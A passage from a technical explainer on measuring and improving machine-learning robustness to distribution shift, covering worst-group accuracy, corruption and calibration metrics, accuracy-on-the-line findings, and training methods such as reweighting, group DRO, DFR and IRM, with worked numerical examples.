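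| Keep the version with the highest | Points lost, average of six datasets | Points lost on CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (classes count equally) | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| AUC | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 |

A team can lose 31 points on the worst group just by changing when it stops training. Choosing the stopping point by worst-class accuracy recovered nearly all of that loss, and it requires no group labels, only the class labels that every validation set already has.

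Selecting the model with the highest worst-class accuracy does not help on some datasets. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the setting model was right for 90% of each class and the shape model for 85%, so this rule would select the setting model, which gets every outdoor cat wrong. The rule works when the neglected group lowers the accuracy of its whole class, as it will if one class is rare. When the shortcut affects the classes equally, someone has to label the settings in at least part of the validation set.

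Group labels can't help if the validation set contains no examples of a group. If it has no night-time photographs, for example, the team can't compare versions of the model on them and chooses on other grounds.

Accuracy measured on a handful of examples is imprecise. In CheXpert, the smallest group has 506 of 167,093 training images. If the 22,280 validation images have the same proportions, about 67 of them belong to that group, and a measured accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 20 examples, each image changes the measured accuracy by 5 points. If two models have true accuracies of 85% and 80% on the group and their errors are independent, the worse model will score higher on 20 examples about a quarter of the time and tie about 15% of the time.

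Taking the minimum accuracy over several small groups biases the score downward. If a model is 80% accurate on each of eight groups and the team tests it on 50 examples from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 72% on average. A team that divides its data more finely will therefore tend to report a lower worst-group accuracy for the same model. Models can only be compared fairly on the same groups, and the team should report the group sizes along with the score.

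### Mean corruption error

For corruptions, a team can make its own test set by adding noise, blur, fog and so on to ordinary test images at several severities. The usual summary is mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, it adds up the model's error rates over five severities and divides by the same sum for a fixed reference model:

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (R₁ + … + R₅)

The mCE is the average of this ratio over all the corruptions. For ImageNet, the reference is AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Dividing by its errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also lets the reference model influence the ranking. Take two corruptions, with the error rates already averaged over severities (again invented):

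| | Error under noise | Error under blur | Plain average | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Model E | 40% | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Model F | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 69% |

Model E makes fewer errors, but model F has the lower mCE because the reference model was good at blur, so each point gained there counts double. Neither average shows that F fails on 60% of noisy images.

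A model may also have a low mCE simply because it is better at the task. If a new network's error rate is 10 points lower than its predecessor's on both clean and corrupted images, its mCE improves even though corruption still raises the error rate by the same amount.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to the study's natural shifts, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object, weakly at most.

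### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. They give an example in which one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

Comparing the drops is not a good solution either, because accurate models have less room to fall. Effective robustness compares each model with what one would expect from its standard accuracy:

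effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

The baseline β comes from a set of models trained without any special measures for robustness. The team plots their accuracies on the two tests and fits a line, after rescaling both axes. A common choice of scale is the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. So 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28, and the scale has no upper end. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, which has nearly the same shape.) The baseline is then

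β(x) = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(x) + b)

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line.

Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.4. A typical model with 80% in-distribution accuracy should then score Φ(0.84 − 0.4), or 67%, on the shifted test, and one with 90% should score 81%. The 80% model scored 75%, 8 points above expectation, while the 90% model scored 76%, 5 points below. On the same line, a model with 50% in-distribution accuracy should drop 15.5 points and one with 99% should drop 1.7. The gap between the two tests can therefore shrink just because in-distribution accuracy is higher.

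A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily useful, since it can rise above the line by becoming much worse on the standard test and only a little worse on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's OOD accuracy when an intervention is applied. In their video tests, they scored each model on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Models trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of these tests. But among ResNet-50 models, that training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average, so a user would have been better off with a model that had lower effective robustness.

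The measure also depends on which models define the baseline. If those models have widely different out-of-distribution accuracies at the same in-distribution accuracy, there is no expected value to compare with.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how often such a line exists. They trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest neighbours and random forests as well as neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on a test set from the training distribution on one axis and accuracy on a shifted test set on the other, both on the probit scale.

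The points fell very close to a line for many shifts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | A repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A repeat of the collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
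| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines relating OOD accuracy to i.i.d. accuracy lay below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the settings moved a model along the line, although some pre-trained models lie above it. For these shifts, a team could improve OOD accuracy by improving i.i.d. accuracy, and an i.i.d. test would correctly rank the models by OOD accuracy.

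Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear trend. In Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumour in patches of lymph-node tissue, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Results also departed from the linear trend for some artificial corruptions, most clearly Gaussian noise, and for wildlife photographs with a different split of the training and test data.

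An R² of 0.99 is of limited use for choosing between two good models. The plots cover models from very poor to very good, and a line can fit that whole range well even if the ten best models change order. This matters because teams usually choose among models that perform similarly.

### Label noise can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which better in-distribution accuracy goes with worse out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In one experiment, a network had to sort handwritten digits into "below five" and "five or above". The digits had colours that partly matched the labels, and some of the training labels were wrong. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD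 accuracy when more were wrong.

The team then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the team corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, the accuracies moved in opposite directions, but only among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Among the other networks, the two accuracies were still positively correlated, but more weakly.

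Sanyal and colleagues explain how fitting wrong labels can make a linear classifier less robust to distribution shift. The features that determine the class can't account for a wrong label, so to fit one, the classifier has to put weight on nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the class. These small weights do little harm in distribution, but their effects add up when a shift moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction.

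Suppose each wrong label leads the classifier to put a weight of 0.05 on one more nuisance feature, and the shift moves each of those features by 0.1 in the harmful direction. Each feature then lowers the score by 0.005. If 1% of labels are wrong, a training set of 10,000 examples has 100 wrong labels, so a test example with a score of 1 falls to 0.5 and is still classified correctly. A training set of 100,000 has 1,000 wrong labels, so the same test example falls to −4 and is misclassified. Adding data can therefore lower OOD accuracy while in-distribution accuracy improves, as it did in the team's simulations.

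A noise rate of one half is extreme, and the researchers deliberately built a spurious correlation into both datasets, so the experiments show that the line can reverse but not that it often does. Still, neural networks commonly reach zero training error, and labels from the web are rarely clean. A team whose model reaches zero training error on noisy labels can test an earlier checkpoint on the shifted data before assuming that the most accurate checkpoint is also the most robust.

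### What pooled test sets conceal

Even where accuracy on a shifted test set rises linearly with accuracy on the original one, the relationship may not hold for every part of the shifted set. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh et al., 2022) tracked individual images across models of increasing accuracy and found that better models did worse on some of them. In a picture of a Dalmatian with a football, for example, only the more accurate models detected the ball, which made them less likely to predict "Dalmatian". Ambiguous or wrong labels explained some of these cases but not all. From a larger collection of photographs, the team selected 1,000 images on which accuracy fell by nearly 20% as CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by 20%.

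Those images were a small, hand-picked set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) examines how large such a set could be. Its method, OODSelect, starts from a record of which OOD examples each of several hundred to several thousand models gets right. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights to minimize the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. A penalty keeps the selection at a chosen size.

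The table gives the largest selections they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides from hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
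| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. The signs can differ because correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep. Suppose that switching from a weaker to a stronger model lowers accuracy from 70% to 68% on the selected images and raises it from 50% to 80% on the rest. Total accuracy then rises from 65.4% to 70.8%, so the stronger model is the better choice for the hospital as a whole, even though it is slightly worse for most of its patients.

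This also limits what one can conclude from the table. A correlation of −0.60 could go with a loss of 20 points or of half a point. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the university's account of the work, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This is possible, but the percentages are the sizes of selections with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and the top model need not come last, or even near last, in such a selection.

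A set of 71,433 images has so many possible subsets that the method could find patterns in noise. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Random selections of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and selections of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the method isn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. These checks make the result hard to dismiss as chance.

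The checks don't show whether anyone could recognise the affected patients in advance. The selected wildlife photographs shared visible features, such as partly hidden animals and infrared imaging. The selected chest X-rays were less distinctive. One category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) was present in 68% of them and 61% of the full set. Salaudeen and colleagues are also more cautious in the published abstract, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling, than in the preprint, where they wrote "is often".

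*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that if better in-distribution accuracy always improves results on a benchmark, the benchmark does not contain a shift that makes shortcuts harmful, so a method for avoiding shortcuts has no advantage there. This would explain why ERM so often wins on such benchmarks. Although these test sets come from real hospitals and cameras, they are not a random sample of the situations in which people use models, so they are poor evidence of how common harmful reversals are.

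### Calibration error

A model that is less accurate under shift may still be safe to use if its confidence falls too, because people can then check the doubtful cases. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the agreement between confidence and accuracy. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

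ECE = (n₁/n) · |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_B/n) · |acc_B − conf_B|

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 75% are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 5 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.05. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy, is only 0.01 because overconfidence in the first bin nearly cancels underconfidence in the second. The signed gap shows the direction of an error, but isn't a good measure of its size.

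Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and a model is 80% confident in every prediction but right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women, its ECE is zero. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the class frequencies can also have an ECE of zero, although it cannot tell one case from another.

Two other measures avoid this by scoring each prediction separately. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.11 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). With two classes, it is 0.02 and 1.62 for the same values of p. Both measures depend on calibration as well as accuracy, so a change in either score does not show whether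 calibration or accuracy changed.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether calibration on clean data predicts calibration under shift. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 unmodified image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) for four sets of satellite and aerial images. Half of the encoders had learned from such images and most of the others from everyday photographs. The team added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities.

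On clean images, encoders trained on satellite images and general encoders performed about equally well, with an average accuracy of about 84% and an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.04. Average accuracy over all the encoders was 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Confidence fell much less, so the ECE under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across encoders. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, the ECE under moderate cloud was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones, compared with 0.023 and 0.024 on clean images.

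The team compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The 16 encoders form 120 pairs.

| Ranking on clean images | Ranking under shift | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy, moderate cloud | 0.39 | About 83 |
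| Accuracy | ECE, moderate cloud | 0.27 | About 76 |
| ECE | ECE, moderate cloud | 0.07 | About 64 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, moderate sensor noise | 0.05 | About 63 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy, severe sensor noise | −0.13 | About 52 |

Chance would give 60 pairs, so choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images was hardly better than choosing at random for calibration under cloud. The best choice also depended on the corruption. The Swin-Tiny encoder had the lowest ECE under moderate cloud (0.09) but ranked in the middle under motion blur.

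With only 16 encoders, each τ is imprecise. Encoders that are nearly tied on clean images would also change places if the clean test were repeated, so not all of the reshuffling is due to the shift. Under severe noise, every encoder was close to guessing, so their order means little. The evidence is stronger for calibration under cloud, where the encoders differed widely and kept much the same order from moderate to severe cloud (τ = 0.72), a stable ranking that the clean test did not reveal.

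Two common fixes, temperature scaling and averaging five classifiers, did not counteract the overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a constant to make it more or less confident, but it takes that constant from clean data. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues also found that confident mistakes remained when the model could pass on its least confident predictions, so a clean ECE of 0.03 does not justify relying on human review of those predictions in bad weather.

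### Rewording questions for language models

With language models, it is often unclear what a new test set changes. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets capture the failures that matter in deployment. They compare OOD results with specific weaknesses documented in question-answering models. Rewording the questions is a narrower test, but its results are easier to interpret. Evaluators write several versions of each question with the same meaning, so any difference in the answers must come from the wording or from randomness in the model, which they can measure by repeating the same version.

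Three scores are common. The mean is the share of correct answers across all versions of all questions. The worst-case score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version. Consistency is the share of pairs of versions of the same question that receive the same answer, right or wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each written in five versions. Model G answers 85 questions correctly in every version, and for each of the other 15 it gives the same wrong answer in all five versions. Model H answers 60 questions correctly in every version and answers each of the other 40 correctly in four of the five versions.

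| | Mean | Worst case | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Model H | 92% | 60% | 84% |

For each of H's 40 unstable questions, 6 of the 10 pairs of versions agree. H is the better model for a user who asks each question once, in whatever words come to mind. G is better if someone will exploit the wording that fails, or if two customers with the same question must get the same answer. Consistency should not be the only metric, since a model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question is perfectly consistent.

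The worst-case score and worst-group accuracy both take a minimum and an average, but in opposite orders. Worst-group accuracy averages within each group and then takes the lowest average, so it reveals a kind of question that the model is bad at. The worst-case score takes the lowest result for each question and then averages over questions, so a model can score badly even if no one wording is harder than the rest. H's failures could be spread evenly over the five versions, in which case H would score 92% on each one.

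The worst-case score also falls as the team adds versions. If a model gets each version right with 98% probability, independently of the others, it will get all five versions right for 90% of questions, but all fifty right for only 36%. Two published worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions, and preferably the same versions. Someone also has to check that each version still has the same correct answer, because a model should change its answer when the meaning changes.

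Extra versions of a question do not make the sample larger, just as the fifty images of one patient did not, so the margin of error for G is that of 100 questions, not 500.

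## Adding sources, balancing and reweighting the training data

When a model does badly at a new hospital, the usual remedy is to add training data from more hospitals. This often works, but it can introduce a new shortcut, and the team may then have to discard or reweight some of the data it just collected.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy on four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest). They trained each image network to recognise one of nine labels (seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding"). They used each hospital as the original source and added each of the other three in turn, which gave 12 combinations and, with nine labels, 108 settings.

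In each setting, they trained one model on data from the original hospital alone and another on data from both hospitals. They tested both models on new patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease. This test favours the second model because it was trained on images from both hospitals. Yet its worst-group accuracy was lower than the first model's in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%.

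Adding a second hospital also makes the training set larger, which should help by itself. When the team cut the combined set down to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so part of the benefit of adding a hospital came from having more images.

### How the hospital becomes a cue

Compton and colleagues attribute the declines to differences between the datasets in how common each disease is. For example, 26.0% of the CheXpert images show edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 1.2% of the PadChest images. About 98% of edema cases in the combined data come from CheXpert, so the hospital an image came from is a strong clue to its label, even though it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are ill.

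Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray is ten times as common in patients with edema as in others (an invented figure). A patient with this shadow has a 78% probability of edema at CheXpert's disease rate and an 11% probability at PadChest's. A model that can recognise the hospital will therefore diagnose edema in the CheXpert patient but not in the PadChest patient, although both X-rays show the same shadow.

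Those probabilities are correct as long as neither hospital's disease rate changes, so using the hospital as a cue can raise average accuracy. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that training on two sources improved average accuracy and AUC on patients from both, as Compton and colleagues note. But the model misses more of the PadChest patients who have edema, and its probabilities will be wrong if the disease rates change.

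To check this explanation, Compton and colleagues divided the test patients into those the hospital cue would classify correctly and those it would misclassify. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second. This is good evidence for the shortcut, because a model that had only become less likely to diagnose disease would have done better on healthy patients and worse on ill patients at both hospitals.

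The hospital is also very easy to detect from an X-ray. A network that saw only an 8 × 8 pixel patch from the centre of each image identified which of four hospitals it came from 73% of the time. The disease models had learned this information too, since a simple classifier using their internal features could tell any two hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals the model had never seen. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease.

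Adding training data from a second hospital nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia, even though the rates of both diseases differ widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model gains more from using the hospital as a cue. For most diseases, the results were worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

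### Which added sources help

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) consider a hospital that has used all its own data and wants a better model for its patients. Adding data from another hospital reduces the error that comes from having a small sample, but it also makes the training data less like the first hospital's patients.

If distances between distributions simply averaged, the distance from the training data to the target would be

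distance = (n₁/n) · δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) · δ₂

where n₁ of the n examples come from the original source, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the distances of the two sources from the target. With 1,500 patients at a distance of 0.1, adding 1,500 at a distance of 0.5 raises the total to 0.3, and adding 13,500 raises it to 0.46. Real measures of distance don't average exactly like this, but Shen and colleagues prove that the distance still rises if the new source is far enough from the target. A greater distance raises the upper bound on the error, but the error itself may still fall.

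One study used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals to predict which patients would die. Each hospital supplied records from 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. Adding hospital 443's data to the training set raised the AUC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

To choose sources in advance, the team trained a classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's. If the classifier can't separate them, the two hospitals are similar. For hospital 199, this gave the following results with logistic regression:

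| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

The three least similar hospitals included one where 1.9% of patients died, compared with 5–10% at the others. This fits the finding about disease rates in X-rays.

However, the similarity score correlates only weakly with the change in AUC from training at one hospital and testing at another. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation was −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex and race between the hospitals did not correlate significantly with the change. At most hospitals, each test included only about 20 to 40 deaths, so small differences in AUC are uncertain even after averaging 25 runs.

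A higher AUC did not guarantee a better result for every group either. Adding the three most similar hospitals lowered worst-group accuracy at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%, while the same strategy raised it from 58% to 83% at hospital 443. Shen and colleagues attribute the reversal to small group sizes. A team should therefore use the similarity score to decide which sources to try, then compare models trained with and without each source on the team's own patients.

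### Balancing by discarding data

If a difference in disease rates creates the shortcut, an obvious correction is to equalize the rates. Undersampling does this by discarding examples. Compton and colleagues kept every image from the hospital with the higher disease rate and discarded images of healthy patients from the other hospital until the rates matched.

CheXpert's edema rate is 26.0%, while PadChest has only about 1,230 edema cases among 100,000 images. Raising PadChest's rate to 26.0% means removing all but about 3,500 of its healthy patients. The hospital an image came from then no longer predicts the edema label, but 95% of the PadChest images are gone.

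Balancing usually helped where adding the second hospital's data had done harm. In 45 of those 47 settings, the balanced data gave better worst-group accuracy than the unbalanced data, but only 33 of the 45 results were better than training on the original hospital alone. Where the second hospital's data had already helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 settings, probably because it discarded so many images.

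Across all settings, training on balanced data from two hospitals did worse than training on data from one hospital 27% of the time. When the training set size was held constant, that figure fell to 16%. Balancing therefore makes most sense when disease rates differ greatly between the hospitals and the team has enough images to discard some.

Balancing can also fail for a reason unrelated to lost data. Suppose a hazy X-ray can result from either disease or an old scanner. In balanced data, disease and scanner are unrelated overall, but among hazy images they are related, because either one explains the haze and so makes the other less likely. A model that can identify the scanner with certainty can allow for its effect. If the model is uncertain, its estimate of the disease depends on a guess about the scanner. Compton and colleagues found some support for this. Balancing failed most often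 for atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), and the features of the atelectasis models were also the least predictive of the hospital, at 93% compared with 99%.

### Importance weights

Instead of discarding common examples, a team can count rare ones more heavily. The importance weight of group g is

w_g = share of g in the target data / share of g in the training data

Multiplying each example's loss by its weight makes the average training loss an estimate of the loss on the target data.

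*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. If the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the target distribution, each of those 56 images gets a weight of 0.25/0.0117, or about 21. Undersampling to equal groups would keep only 4 × 56 = 224 images, while weighting keeps all 4,795.

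Weights cannot make up for conditions that are missing from the data. If the data contains no night-time photographs, there are none to weight. Weights also add no information about a rare group, because the network trains on the same 56 birds more often and may memorise them.

Memorising also makes reweighting less effective in large neural networks, which can fit every training example almost perfectly. Once the loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying it by 21 still gives a number close to zero, so the example's weight hardly affects the final model. Reweighting matters only if something prevents the network from fitting every example this closely.

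### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights depend on the size of each group, but a small group may be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the losses instead. It looks for the model with the smallest value of

max(L₁, …, L_G)

where L_g is the average training loss on group g. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and alternate between two steps. They first update the weights:

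new q_g = q_g · exp(η · L_g) / [q₁ · exp(η · L₁) + … + q_G · exp(η · L_G)]

They then change the model slightly to reduce the weighted loss q₁L₁ + … + q_G L_G. The step size η controls how quickly the weights respond.

For example, two groups might start with equal weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of 1, the update multiplies their weights by e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^1.2 = 3.32, which gives 0.61 and 1.66. Dividing each by their sum, 2.27, gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, so the next change to the model mostly helps the second group. If both losses stayed the same, another update would raise the second group's weight to 0.88. Once its loss falls below the first group's, its weight starts to fall.

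This procedure takes less than 5% longer per pass through the data than ordinary training. It can also find models that no fixed weights would produce. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0. (For convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to settle in, suitable fixed weights always exist, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.)

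Group DRO has the same problem as importance weights when the model memorises the training data. Sagawa and colleagues show this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model has to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

| | ERM, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
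|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Under the usual settings, both methods classify nearly every training photograph correctly, so group DRO has no worse-performing group to prioritise. The network has memorised many of the photographs of blond men without learning what would identify other blond men. Penalising large weights or stopping training early prevents this memorisation, but the network can then no longer classify every training photograph correctly. ERM loses accuracy on blond men because they are few, while group DRO loses some accuracy on other groups.

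The team also compared group DRO with weighting all groups equally, choosing each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. MultiNLI is a language task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
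|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Giving the groups equal weight, which is simpler than group DRO, accounted for most of the gain on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, equal weights did worse than ERM, apparently because they gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

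Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training continues to favour the small group even after the measured losses are equal. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

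### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR), which starts from a network that already relies on a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes DFR as assuming that the network has learned the right features as well as the misleading ones, but that its last layer, which combines them into a prediction, gives the misleading ones too much weight.

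The method has three steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Put together a smaller dataset with the same number of examples from every group.
3. Keep all the earlier layers fixed and retrain the last layer on the balanced set.

In the earlier example with cows and camels, one model added 0.8 times the background cue to the shape cue. In a balanced set, half of the cows stand on sand and half of the camels on grass, so the background doesn't help predict the animal. Retraining on this set moves the background's weight from 0.8 towards zero and keeps the weight on shape.

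DFR is quick and needs group labels only for the balanced set. In the original experiments, that set was a quarter the size of the training data and gave results similar to group DRO's. The set should preferably contain examples that the network has not seen, because the network may have memorised its training examples. The smallest group limits the size of the whole set, so eight images of cows on sand allow only 32 images in total.

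The assumption can also be wrong. If the earlier layers never learned to detect an animal's shape, reweighting their output will not recover it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

The previous methods need someone to identify the misleading cue, at least by defining groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs only data from several environments, such as different hospitals or time periods. It is designed to learn features whose relationship with the label is the same in every environment.

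Suppose the photographs of cats and dogs come from two websites. The setting indicates the right animal in 95% of photographs on one site and 85% on the other, while shape is right in 85% on both. In the pooled data, the setting is right 90% of the time, so ERM gives it more weight than shape. But if the cues fail independently, the best weight for a cue that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.94 for the setting on one site and 1.73 on the other, and 1.73 for shape on both. Among models that use only shape, the same model can therefore be optimal on both sites, but no single weight for the setting is right for both.

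In practice, IRM adds a penalty to the loss in each environment e:

L_e(f) + λ · (slope of L_e(s · f) at s = 1)²

Here s multiplies all the model's scores. If a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, and the training objective includes a penalty weighted by λ. A model based on shape alone has a slope of zero at both sites.

IRM can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relationship to the label differs between environments. If the setting predicted the label correctly 90% of the time on both sites, it would look as stable as a genuine cause. Differences in how common the labels are can also make a real signal look unstable. In the influenza example, a patient with a fever was much more likely to have influenza in winter than in summer. If the two seasons were two clinics, even a real symptom would fail IRM's test, and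 the method might penalise it. Data from hospitals with different disease rates therefore need balancing before IRM is applied.

### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

Domain generalisation is a harder test than groups chosen to match a known shortcut, because the model is trained on several sources and then tested on a new one, such as sketches after training on photographs and cartoons. By 2020, many papers had reported methods that beat ERM at this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that compares such methods, including IRM and group DRO, using the same datasets and the same procedure for choosing settings.

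Its carefully tuned ERM did better than all previously published results, and no algorithm beat it by a significant margin under equal conditions. The gains in earlier papers had come at least partly from weak baselines. Selecting models with validation data from the training sources also gave better results than holding out one source at a time.

Three years later, *ERM++* (2023) reported that further tuning of ordinary training (ERM) beat both the earlier ERM baselines and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

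These results are compatible with group DRO's 41-point gain on CelebA, where the training data included blond men labelled as a group and the test measured accuracy on that group. In DomainBed, the new source has no training examples, and nobody knows which cue will fail. The new source may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to test ERM against eight specialised methods on action recognition, motor faults and sentiment analysis. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only "marginal improvements" over ERM and that none is consistently best.

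Their tables are more favourable to specialised methods than that summary suggests. The following figures are average accuracies on new sources after training on several others:

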